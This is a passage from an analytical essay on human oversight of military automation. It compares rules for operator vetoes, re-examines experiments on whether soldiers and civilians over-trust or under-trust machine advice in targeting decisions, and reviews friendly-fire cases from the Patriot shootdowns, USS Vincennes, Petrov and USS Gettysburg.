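| Fire only if both judge it hostile | 5 | 65 | 110 | 70 | 590 |
| Fire if either judges it hostile | 65 | 5 | 590 | 70 | 110 |

An operator's veto nearly halves the harm from mistakes when a wrongful strike is much worse than a missed threat, as it may be when an analyst has hours to decide whether to bomb a house. The veto increases the harm when the two mistakes are equally bad, and nearly triples it when a missed threat is much worse. Defending a base against a missile that could kill everyone there resembles this last case, if the harmless objects are birds or debris and not airliners. The best rule in that case lets the operator add a target that the machine missed, but not remove one.

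If the operator overrules the machine every time they disagree, in either direction, the final decisions are the ones she would have made alone. Those are worse than the machine's in all three columns, so giving the human the final say is a bad rule for this pair if she uses it that way.

The table also leaves out delay. If an operator needs 15 seconds to check a missile that will arrive in 20, the time she spends checking may get people killed even if she ends up agreeing with the machine. This is the reasoning behind automatic modes such as the Patriot's.

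A more accurate machine also weakens the case for a veto. If the machine is right 99% of the time and the operator is still right 75% of the time, an object that the machine classifies as hostile and she thinks is harmless has a 97% chance of being hostile. If a wrongful strike is nine times as bad as missing a hostile object, her veto does more harm than good once the machine's accuracy in the field passes about 96%.

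The operator sometimes has information the machine lacks. For instance, the machine may give a 99% probability that a vehicle beside a barn is hostile, when a friendly patrol has just radioed that it is parked there. If such a message is 100 times as likely when the vehicle is friendly as when it is hostile, the probability of a hostile vehicle falls to about 50%, and the operator should hold fire. An army with a very accurate machine might therefore reasonably let operators override it when they have separate information, but not when they have only glanced at the same image.

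The hardest case is when a threat leaves no time for a person to check the machine, and the machine is not accurate enough to act alone. Bainbridge argued that nobody should build an industrial plant with this problem if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. An army can't always avoid the threat, but it can avoid putting an air-defense battery where airliners cross its field of fire, or leave automatic firing off while they do.

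## Do soldiers trust AI too much or too little in experiments?

An operator's power to overrule a machine is useful only if she uses it at the right times. Several research teams have tested whether people defer to machines too much or too little by giving cadets, serving troops or civilians a military decision and a machine's advice about it. Their results seem to contradict one another. Civilians abandoned correct answers when a robot that was guessing disagreed with them, Israeli personnel trusted a machine less than they trusted a human analyst, and software labels had no apparent effect on whether Australian cadets decided to shoot.

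### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest of these experiments is Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which tested 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants learned to tell their own side's aircraft from the enemy's by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden.

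Participants gave an answer, received advice from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested or as still undergoing testing. In fact, they chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was no better than a coin toss. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no advice and no second chance.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People who knew a little were the most likely to follow it too readily, and the tendency levelled off among those who knew most.

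Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the 2022 sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the researchers estimated the probability of such a switch at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

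### What the percentages count

The adjusted figures are about twice the raw ones because they cover only rounds with wrong advice, which makes them the better measure of how often wrong advice changed people's minds. The raw figures seem to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed a wrong answer. This is consistent with the paper's count of 516 rounds, since 236 cadets with five easier rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, would give about 524.

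The same denominator causes a more serious problem for the paper's other main result. Kahn and colleagues report algorithm aversion in 44.4% of the cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's, and conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted incorrect advice. For the cadets, 44.4% is 229 rounds. If the advice was right in half of the 516 rounds, the counts would be roughly these:

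| Advice from the AI | Cadet switched to it | Cadet kept the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (about 258 rounds) | 20 | about 238 |
| Right (about 258 rounds) | about 29 | 229 |

A cadet who kept her first answer after correct advice may have already agreed with the AI rather than rejected its advice. If all 229 cases were rejections, the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in 229 of about 258 rounds, or 89% of the time. But their first answers were right 77% of the time, so in most of the 229 cases the cadet was probably right from the start.

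If cadets were as accurate in these rounds as in practice, about 199 of their 258 first answers were right. Correct advice could have helped in the other 59 rounds, and cadets accepted it in 29 of them, or about half. They also gave up about 20 of the 199 right answers, or about one in ten, when the AI contradicted them. The time limit may have made them less accurate than in practice. If only 65% of their first answers were right, they accepted about a third of the corrections they needed and gave up about 12% of their right answers.

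These are estimates from the published totals, but under either assumption the cadets were much better at telling good advice from bad than the headline figures suggest. They still refused plenty of good advice, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this may show confidence in their own answers as much as distrust of the machine. The study also couldn't measure omission errors, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

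### Did training make the difference?

The cadets were better at the task than the public, as well as less easily misled. The public scored 52% in practice, close to the 50% expected from guessing. People who are guessing have little to lose by following an adviser, particularly one described as extensively tested, so some of what the paper counts as the public's automation bias may have been a sensible choice.

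Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, and the gap between the groups remained. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill, because someone who guessed every time would have a 19% chance of getting at least four right.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the result to training, but the experiment had no group of untrained cadets for comparison. The cadets did know more about AI than the public, but knowledge of and experience with AI did not predict who followed wrong advice after the researchers controlled for other differences. The academy's AI teaching is therefore less likely to explain the gap between cadets and the public, although its general military training still might. Horowitz, a co-author, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military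 right now".

Other differences between the cadets and the public could also have contributed. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, for a bonus of 0.1% of the points in their course, and the more conscientious ones may have been more likely to volunteer. The cadets were all at an American academy, while the public came from nine countries. The public also took part three years earlier, when most people had less experience of AI. Knowing about technology might affect people's willingness to follow an AI's advice, although Kahn and colleagues argue that the time gap matters little because recognising an aircraft's tail does not depend on such knowledge.

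Cadets also changed their answers more often when told the adviser had been "extensively" tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it was still being tested (4.6%). The public changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made no significant difference to either group. Elsewhere the paper gives overall switching rates of 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, roughly double the rates in this comparison, without explaining the difference. The ratio between the two testing conditions is therefore safer to use than the percentages.

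Relying more on a tested adviser is good practice when the claim about testing is true. In this experiment the claim was uninformative, since both advisers were right half the time. An army can expect cadets like these to rely more on software if they are told it has passed its tests, whether or not it is reliable.

General trust in AI barely predicted how the cadets and the public would behave. On a scale from 0 to 1, the cadets' average trust score was 0.61 and the public's was 0.59, yet the public followed wrong advice about twice as often.

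### A replica of a targeting system

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to the enemy. People who approve air strikes rarely face such a clear question, and they often can't see the evidence. Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky studied these decisions in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

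Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from a machine. The difference was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, and he criticises legal scholars for assuming that officers will approve without question whatever a machine proposes. The experiment is strong evidence against the claim that soldiers automatically trust machines more than people. It had far more participants than the other military experiments, and not all of them were students.

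It is weaker evidence that soldiers trust machines too little. In an invented example, a headquarters receives 100 proposed strikes from human analysts and 100 from software, and 70 in each group are sound. If the staff approve 95 of the analysts' proposals and 90 of the software's, they trust the software less. They still trust it too much, because at least 20 of the 90 software proposals they approved are unsound. Comparing approval rates shows which source people prefer, but showing whether they approve too many strikes requires a separate measure of accuracy.

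Preferring the human source can also be reasonable. An officer may know from experience how often human analysts are wrong, but not how often the software is. If so, she has a reason to hold back other than disliking machines, and that reason becomes stronger as the number of civilians at risk rises. By varying the source, the Israeli experiments tested one half of algorithm aversion, whether people hold back because a machine produced the output. The West Point experiment tested the other half, whether people reject correct outputs, though it counted them badly.

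Added information might close the gap because participants who can see what a recommendation is based on can judge the case itself, rather than having to judge "the system" that recommends the strike. The source then matters less. According to a reader's comment under *AI for Military Support*, a 2026 blog post by Bruce Schneier, the strike scenarios in the second experiment came with three points of source data, while those in the first did not. If that is right, the effect of the information is inferred from comparing two separate experiments, and other differences between them may have contributed.

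Closing the gap also wouldn't necessarily improve decisions. If officers treat three details as proof that someone has checked the target, source data could make wrong recommendations more convincing, as the chatbot did in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment. To test this, researchers would have to add details that point to a mistake, such as an old date on a photograph, and count how many people notice.

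According to the reader's comment, participants who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives. An army that studies only its soldiers' attitudes to AI could miss other influences on how readily they approve a target.

### To shoot or not to shoot

*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes a 2024 experiment with 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each cadet played a gunner covering a reconnaissance party with a remotely controlled weapon, and watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the party. The cadet could move a crosshair and click to shoot, or let the clip run to its end. The order was to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent.

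The stranger produced a rifle or other gun in half the clips and a camera or phone in the rest. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect labels, and others had none. The labels were like those of Athena AI, a commercial system that marks and names objects on a screen.

The first 54 cadets saw clear footage, and the labels had no significant effect on whether they made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need help. They darkened and blurred the footage and tested another 27 cadets. Accuracy fell from 77.6% to 69.4%, but the labels still had no significant effect. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, give the share of correct decisions with each kind of label:

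| Footage | Correct labels | No labels | Incorrect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

The table probably covers all the clips, although they present it as results for the first set, the one with the rifle and the camera. Each row averages out to the accuracy for both sets together, whereas cadets were right only 61% of the time in the first set when the footage was clear.

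Taken at face value, these figures mean the labels had very little effect, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest one. The 54 cadets in the first round made 648 decisions, or about 216 for each kind of label. Even if the decisions were independent, the margin of error on the 2.7-point difference between correct and incorrect labels would be about 8 points, and in the blurred round it would be about 12. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of the rounds in which they received it. The Australian experiment could have missed an effect of that size, so the two results may not conflict.

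The Australian cadets made many mistakes that good labels could have prevented. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues say the cadets hesitated to shoot, because they were right 96.1% of the time when they should have held fire but 68.9% of the time when they should have shot. Their statistical model predicts the opposite pattern. In one of its examples, a cadet has a 94% chance of deciding correctly when the stranger holds a rifle and only a 32% chance when he holds a camera.

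The numbers are consistent if 96.1% is the share of decisions to hold fire that were right, and 68.9% is the share of decisions to shoot that were right. In that case, cadets with clear footage shot about 94% of the armed strangers and about 42% of the unarmed ones. With blurred footage, they shot about 53% of the unarmed strangers. The camera's unusual shape probably caused most of the mistaken shots. The researchers chose that shape because soldiers may meet unfamiliar objects in real operations.

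Many of the cadets shot a man who was holding a camera, so they had room to improve, but correct labels did not noticeably reduce the errors. This looks like too little reliance on the labels, although the analysis may hide some benefit. It averages the effect of labels over armed and unarmed strangers, and a label can't help much with the armed ones because nearly everyone already recognises a rifle.

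The cadets reported that the labels had more influence. After clips with clear footage and correct labels, 29.1% said the labels had affected their decision positively, 19.1% said negatively, and 51.8% said the labels had no effect. People may notice and consider a label without changing what they do.

### A robot that guessed

Colin Holbrook and colleagues found much stronger deference in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In their simulated drone missions, participants saw a rapid series of pictures, each marked as an enemy or a civilian. One picture then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then agreed or disagreed, and the participant could keep or change the decision.

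The robot's answers were random. When it disagreed with participants, they changed their minds in about two-thirds of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. The researchers had shown them photographs of civilians and of drone strike damage, asked them to treat the task as real, and told them that the robot could be wrong.

These results can be compared with West Point's only if both use the same denominator. Holbrook and colleagues counted how often people switched when the machine disagreed with them. In the aircraft experiment, the advice was right at random half the time, so it should have disagreed with participants in half the rounds, however accurate they were. Cadets switched in an estimated 49 of 258 disagreements (19%), and the public in an estimated 221 of 796 (28%). Even the public switched less than half as often as Holbrook's participants. Military training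 can't explain the difference between those two groups, because neither was chosen for it.

Participants in the drone task could not learn that the robot was useless, because nobody told them afterwards whether they had been right. People can reasonably doubt their own memory when a colleague says he clearly saw a different mark. Following the robot was still a mistake, because participants were right 70% of the time without it.

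### What could explain the disagreement

The experiments differ in so many ways that no single cause can account for all of the results. Their main features are these:

| Experiment | Participants | What the participant could judge for herself | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | US cadets and the public | Aircraft features, after practice | Cadets rarely followed wrong advice; the public did so more often |
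| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | Only the intelligence supplied with the proposed strike | Less willing to strike on machine intelligence than on human intelligence |
| Dobos and colleagues | Australian cadets | Video of the person and the object in his hand | No detectable effect of labels |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Civilians | Only the memory of a brief image | Usually gave way when the robot disagreed |

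#### Whether people can see for themselves

People seem to defer to AI more when they have little evidence of their own. Holbrook's participants, who could not look at the mark again, deferred most often. Participants deferred less often in the aircraft task, where they could check visible features, and in the Australian study, where the clips showed the whole event.

The blurred clips tested this explanation directly, and the results gave it little support. Poorer footage made cadets less accurate but did not make them rely more on the labels. They were also more confident in the blurred round than in the clear one, and stayed confident when they were wrong. People's reliance on a machine may depend on how well they feel they can see, rather than how well they actually see. That fits the drone task, where participants' confidence in their own decisions predicted whether they would reverse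 them. However, the blurred round had only 27 cadets, and a third of them already had experience with such scenarios, compared with 11% in the clear round.

Warnings about mistakes do not explain the difference either. Dobos and colleagues suggest that their cadets may have ignored the labels because they had been told the labels could be wrong, but Holbrook's participants received a similar warning and still followed the robot. A warning may be enough to make people ignore a machine when they think they have a better source, such as their own eyes, but not when they have only a fading memory to rely on.

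This suggests that the gunner may trust the same software too little in one situation and too much in another. When she has a man in her sight, she may trust what she thinks she sees and ignore a correct label identifying the camera he is holding. But she may accept a report of a man who has already gone behind a wall, because she has nothing to compare it with.

#### What people compared the machine with

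The drone experiment and the Israeli one could both be right if soldiers trust software more than their own memory but less than an intelligence officer. In the drone experiment, Holbrook and colleagues asked whether people would give up their own answer, while the Israeli team asked which of two outside sources people preferred to act on.

Only the aircraft experiment made both comparisons, and cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI as for a human analyst (6.5% and 6.1% of trials). The Israeli preference for human sources therefore does not hold for all military personnel, and it may depend on the decision. Approving a strike makes the participant responsible for the deaths that follow, whereas accepting that an aircraft is hostile is a step before attacking it.

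#### What the machine recommends, and what is at stake

In the Israeli experiments, distrusting the machine meant not striking, so someone already reluctant to kill civilians could use the machine's involvement as a reason to refuse. Reluctance alone can't explain the gap between the two groups, because both decided on strikes and only the source differed. But it could make people look harder for faults in the source they know less well.

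A useful test would compare how often officers follow the machine and the human analyst when each recommends calling off a strike. If officers followed the machine less often, they would be showing distrust of machines whether the advice was to strike or to call off a strike. If they followed both equally often, they would be showing caution about killing on a machine's recommendation, which many people would want them to have.

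High stakes do not always make people sceptical. In Israel, the gap between human and machine intelligence grew with collateral damage, but Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot after seeing pictures of civilian victims. Thinking about a child's death may make people want to be right without giving them any way to check whether they are. They may then treat a second opinion as extra protection, even when it is random advice from a machine.

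#### Time and expertise

Time limits don't clearly explain why the experiments' results differ. The aircraft appeared for 7 or 10 seconds and the drone pictures for less than one, which fits the idea that people defer more when rushed. But the very short exposure probably mattered mainly because it left people with weak evidence. None of the experiments gave some participants longer than others to weigh the same advice, so they can't show the effect of time pressure alone.

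The case for expertise is similar. All three groups with a military connection resisted the machine to some degree, and the participants who deferred to it most were civilians, but the groups did different tasks. Only Kahn and colleagues gave cadets and civilians the same task. The cadets did better. Possible reasons include their skill at recognising aircraft, the care they took over a survey set by their own academy, and their training.

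Cadets are also inexperienced operators. Of the 81 Australians, only four had been in combat and only ten had ever operated a remote weapon system. Neither group of cadets could form habits from the system's track record, because the tasks lasted only 10 or 12 rounds. The inattention that Parasuraman and colleagues found took about 20 minutes to appear. These experiments therefore measure how people treat unfamiliar advice, and can't show whether a cadet who resists the advice on the first day will still check it after a month of correct answers.

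#### Nothing real happens

Nobody died or faced an inquiry because of a decision made in these experiments. The Israeli team used an experimental survey with simulated decisions, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The Australian cadets clicked a mouse in a laboratory, and more than four in five had played shooting games. If they really did shoot about four in ten of the simulated unarmed strangers, some may have treated the exercise as another game, in which clicking early has no real consequences.

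Real consequences could make people check an AI's recommendations more carefully or less. A soldier who might kill a civilian has a much better reason to check than a student earning course credit. But she may also be frightened, exhausted and aware that hesitation could kill her own crew, which makes checking harder. In a headquarters, her commander may expect a certain number of approved targets by the evening. The Israeli participants could distrust the machine without falling behind, which may be one reason their caution is so different from the reports of rapid approvals in Gaza. We would need an experiment with a queue of targets, a deadline and a superior asking for results to find out how much of that caution remains under pressure.

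## What do air-defence and missile-warning incidents show?

Air-defence crews armed with live missiles have had only a minute or two to decide whether to trust their equipment. When they shoot down the wrong aircraft, an inquiry usually follows, and investigators can compare what the equipment showed with what the crew believed. In some cases the crew believed a wrong label, and in at least one they believed the opposite of what their instruments had measured.

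### The Tornado that met the criteria for a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, two British Tornado jets were returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. An American Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the battery's radar display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at the crew. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and launched a missile, which killed both men in the Tornado.

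The British inquiry report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence and had about one minute to decide. The US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, with little on the weapons Iraq was known to have or on spotting false alarms.

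The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile from its flight profile and other characteristics. The criteria were broad enough to cover many such missiles from around the world, and a jet descending to land also met them. In the inquiry's view, they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat. The inquiry also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

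IFF did not correct the mistake. The battery's equipment for Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, was working, but the inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure. The battery could not use Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, because nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could contact its headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although a Tornado whose IFF had lost power might not have answered in Mode 1 either.

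The Tornado's crew didn't know about the fault, because some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit, so they had no reason to follow the procedure for flying home without IFF. They took the lack of a warning as a sign that nothing was wrong, just as the gunner does when her screen shows no boxes.

The missing IFF reply may also have misled the Patriot crew by seeming to confirm the missile symbol. The crew saw the symbol, checked the IFF and found no reply. But the software had already used the lack of a reply in choosing the symbol, and the inquiry found that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the classification. The check therefore gave the crew little evidence that was independent of the symbol.

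### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot batteries were involved in two more friendly-fire incidents in the same war. One battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, identified in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* as Lieutenant Nathan White. In the other, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed a radar in response.

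The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined all three incidents. One of the two aircraft that Patriots shot down had been classified as an anti-radiation missile, and the other as a ballistic missile. The first was the Tornado, so the second must have been the F/A-18. The board's full report is classified, and the public summary doesn't separate the software's role in the F/A-18 shootdown from the crew's.

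In automatic mode, a Patriot battery's software can select a target and launch a missile unless a crew member stops it. In semi-automatic mode, a crew member has to give the order to fire. The British inquiry describes the crew launching the missile at the Tornado, so a person made that decision, based on an automatic classification.

The board called the Patriot's operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It thought this design was necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to this war. In 30 days, Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile engaged.

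On these figures, Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,500 sorties flown. Even with an error rate that low, two of their 11 targets, or about 18%, were friendly aircraft, because there were only nine missiles to shoot at.

Even rare IFF faults were dangerous across about 41,000 sorties. A failure on only one sortie in 1,000 would have left about 41 flights unable to identify themselves. The board estimated that about 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, counting repeated observations. It also found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had found the will and money to fix it.

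John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootdowns, described the crews' trust in the Patriot's automation as unwarranted and uncritical. He blamed much of this on training that drilled crews in routines but did little to prepare them to judge an unusual situation. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) quotes a Patriot platoon leader who similarly complained that so much happened at once in the exercises that they only taught people to react.

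Hawley's description is fair, but the crews need not have been unusually gullible, because the Patriot deserved a good deal of trust in its main job. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. It was much less reliable at recognising that a track was not a missile, and crews could not learn about that weakness from its success against real missiles.

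The Tornado's crew might have lived if the Patriot crew had waited, but waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the symbol had been right. The Patriot crew had a poor view of the wider airspace and no easy way to check the symbol. Under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, the crew's error counts as automation bias only if they had a reasonable chance to verify the symbol, which is doubtful given that they had a minute and a radio relay to do it with. The over-reliance lay mainly with the institution that chose the criteria, taught crews to trust them and sent the battery into action without its communications equipment.

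### What Aegis measured, and what the Vincennes crew believed

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that both civilian and military aircraft used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter preparing to attack. Captain Will Rogers ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which destroyed the airliner nine miles away and killed all 290 people on board.

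Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that the ship's Aegis system correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected its output. The Navy's inquiry, published as the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), supports only part of this account. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Aegis measured the aircraft's movements correctly, but the crew misread them. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* reports what the data tapes recorded about identification friend or foe (IFF).

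| | What the equipment recorded | What the crew reported or concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing steadily | Descending |
| Speed | Slow, gradually increasing | As fast as a fighter |
| IFF | Mode III, code 6760 | A Mode II code associated with Iranian F-14s |

These readings did not identify Flight 655 as a civilian airliner. Military aircraft also use Mode III, so the code was consistent with an airliner but did not prove that the aircraft was one. A slow, climbing aircraft in a civilian air corridor was probably an airliner, but the crew had to infer that from the readings. Saying that Aegis "correctly identified" the flight credits the system with a judgement that was the crew's to make.

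The Mode II code is harder to explain, since the tapes don't show the airliner sending one. Bandar Abbas was partly a military airfield, so an operator could have picked up a reply from an aircraft on the ground there and attached it to the wrong track. Height is also easy to misread under pressure. An operator has to compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft is climbing, and a crew expecting an attack may think they see a descent.

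Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, pointed to stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data. The captain, Rogers, had to decide based on what his crew told him. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. A nearby American ship, USS Sides, also tracked the airliner and judged it non-hostile seconds before the Vincennes fired.

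The crew seem to have thought that they were reporting what their equipment showed. This was not over-reliance on Aegis, because they would probably have spared the airliner if they had acted on its measurements. Algorithm aversion doesn't fit well either, since it would require the crew to have noticed the correct readings and rejected them because a computer had produced them. Telling them to trust Aegis more would not have helped, because they already believed that its readings supported their view.

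### Petrov's five missiles

On 26 September 1983, a computerised Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and soon reported four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly believed that the warning was false and did not report an attack to his superiors. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who ask for a "human in the loop" on nuclear decisions have someone like Petrov in mind.

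Petrov later said he doubted the warning because he expected a real American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the satellite system, which was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had put the odds that the warning was real at about even. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently registered on the satellites as the glare of rocket engines.

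Some of his evidence was independent of the satellites, so his judgement was more than a second look at the same data. The number of missiles was particularly informative. Suppose a malfunction would show only a few missiles 90% of the time, and a real first strike would show so few only 1% of the time. Seeing five missiles would then multiply the odds of a malfunction over an attack by 90. These figures are invented, but they show how a person who knows something about the enemy's plans can improve on a sensor that only counts launches.

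The case is still weak evidence that human checks work in general. An officer who dismissed every warning without thinking would have made the same choice as Petrov that night, and would have been right about every false alarm in the Cold War. The case can't show whether Petrov could tell false warnings from real ones, because he never faced a real attack. His decision shows only that he leaned towards "no attack", which was sensible when an attack was so unlikely.

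One success is also weak evidence of how other officers would have acted. If half of them would have reported an attack, another officer on duty would have had an even chance of passing the warning up the chain. A safeguard that depends on who is working that night is unreliable. That officer's superiors might have caught the mistake, or they might have treated the report as confirmation.

### The fault the Gettysburg's watch didn't know about

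On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier had launched strikes on the Houthis in Yemen, who replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew expected. Hours later, as the last jets were returning to the carrier, the Gettysburg fired missiles at two of them. The first crew ejected before the missile reached their F/A-18, and the second crew escaped by accelerating away.

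The cruiser's identification equipment had been failing for some time. Shukla reports that in the week before the incident, the watch officer's logbook recorded an average of 11 faults a day in Mode 5, a newer form of encrypted IFF. IFF failed five more times in the last five hours, and nobody reported those failures up the chain of command. Link 16, the network ships and aircraft use to share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

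Then a new watch that did not know about the IFF malfunction took over in the ship's combat information centre, according to The Washington Times (2025). Meanwhile, the ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead had radar trouble. Some of the people watching the displays thought every friendly aircraft had already landed.

The two jets appeared as "unknown", and the Gettysburg's crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles like the ones the Houthis had fired earlier. According to Shukla's chronology, the ship detected the two tracks at 23:23 GMT and fired the first missile a minute later, while Air Force Times puts the launches between 23:25 and 23:26. Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the officer responsible for monitoring the battle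 did not order the ship to stop firing.

"Unknown" did not mean "hostile", so the crew were not simply following a wrong label. Their mistake was to give a missing IFF reply more weight than it deserved. Suppose that one approaching track in ten is a missile and that missiles never reply:

| Condition of the ship's IFF | Friendly aircraft that show no reply | Chance that a track with no reply is a missile |
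|---|---|---|
| Working well | 1 in 100 | 92% |
| Failing often | 1 in 2 | 18% |

The display would look the same in both cases, so only a crew who knew the condition of the IFF could tell which row applied. The investigation found "expectation and false belief" that the IFF and Link 16 were working properly. The crew therefore relied too much on automation, but they relied on equipment they thought was running normally in the background rather than on a machine's recommendation.

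Accounts differ on how much the equipment mattered. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the firing decision. That is hard to reconcile with the investigation itself, which, as quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, lists the deficient IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances. A Navy officer also told reporters that the IFF problem affected other Aegis ships and was partly a software fault. The Navy has spent over $55 million since the incident to correct deficiencies in Aegis.

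The investigation still blamed the captain and called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Other evidence suggested that the aircraft were friendly. The first jet was flying at 300 knots, descending through 2,000 feet, and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports the finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but failed to intervene forcefully.

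The investigators made that finding with hindsight. They knew that the tracks were friendly and could pick out the information that showed it, while the crew had spent hours dealing with real missiles. But the information existed, and better preparation would have made it easier to use. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had not helped to plan that night's strikes. Its crew had a few printed slides from the briefing, but these left out the plan for the defending fighters. In its official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames the lack of joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group, and the cruiser crew's failure to back one another up forcefully.

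### What the cases share

Sorted by whether the equipment was right and what people did with its output, the cases have little in common:

| Case | Equipment's output | Was it right? | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Anti-radiation missile | No | Accepted it and fired |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Ballistic missile | No | The battery fired, with the crew's part unclear |
| Vincennes | A slow, climbing aircraft | Yes | Believed the opposite and fired |
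| Petrov | A missile attack | No | Rejected it |
| Gettysburg | Unknown | It identified nothing | Assumed missiles and fired |

Crews trusted their systems too much in the Tornado incident and perhaps in the F/A-18 incident. The Gettysburg's crew did so only in the sense that they wrongly assumed their IFF was working. The Vincennes's crew trusted their system too little.

The incidents are more alike in their circumstances than in the errors made. The Tornado and the Gettysburg's targets were all returning to land, and an aircraft about to land descends towards the place the crew is defending, much as an attacking missile might. A missing IFF reply then seemed to confirm the threat, and the people who most needed to know about the IFF fault were unaware of it. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg had also been in combat that day, so they had good reason to expect another attack.

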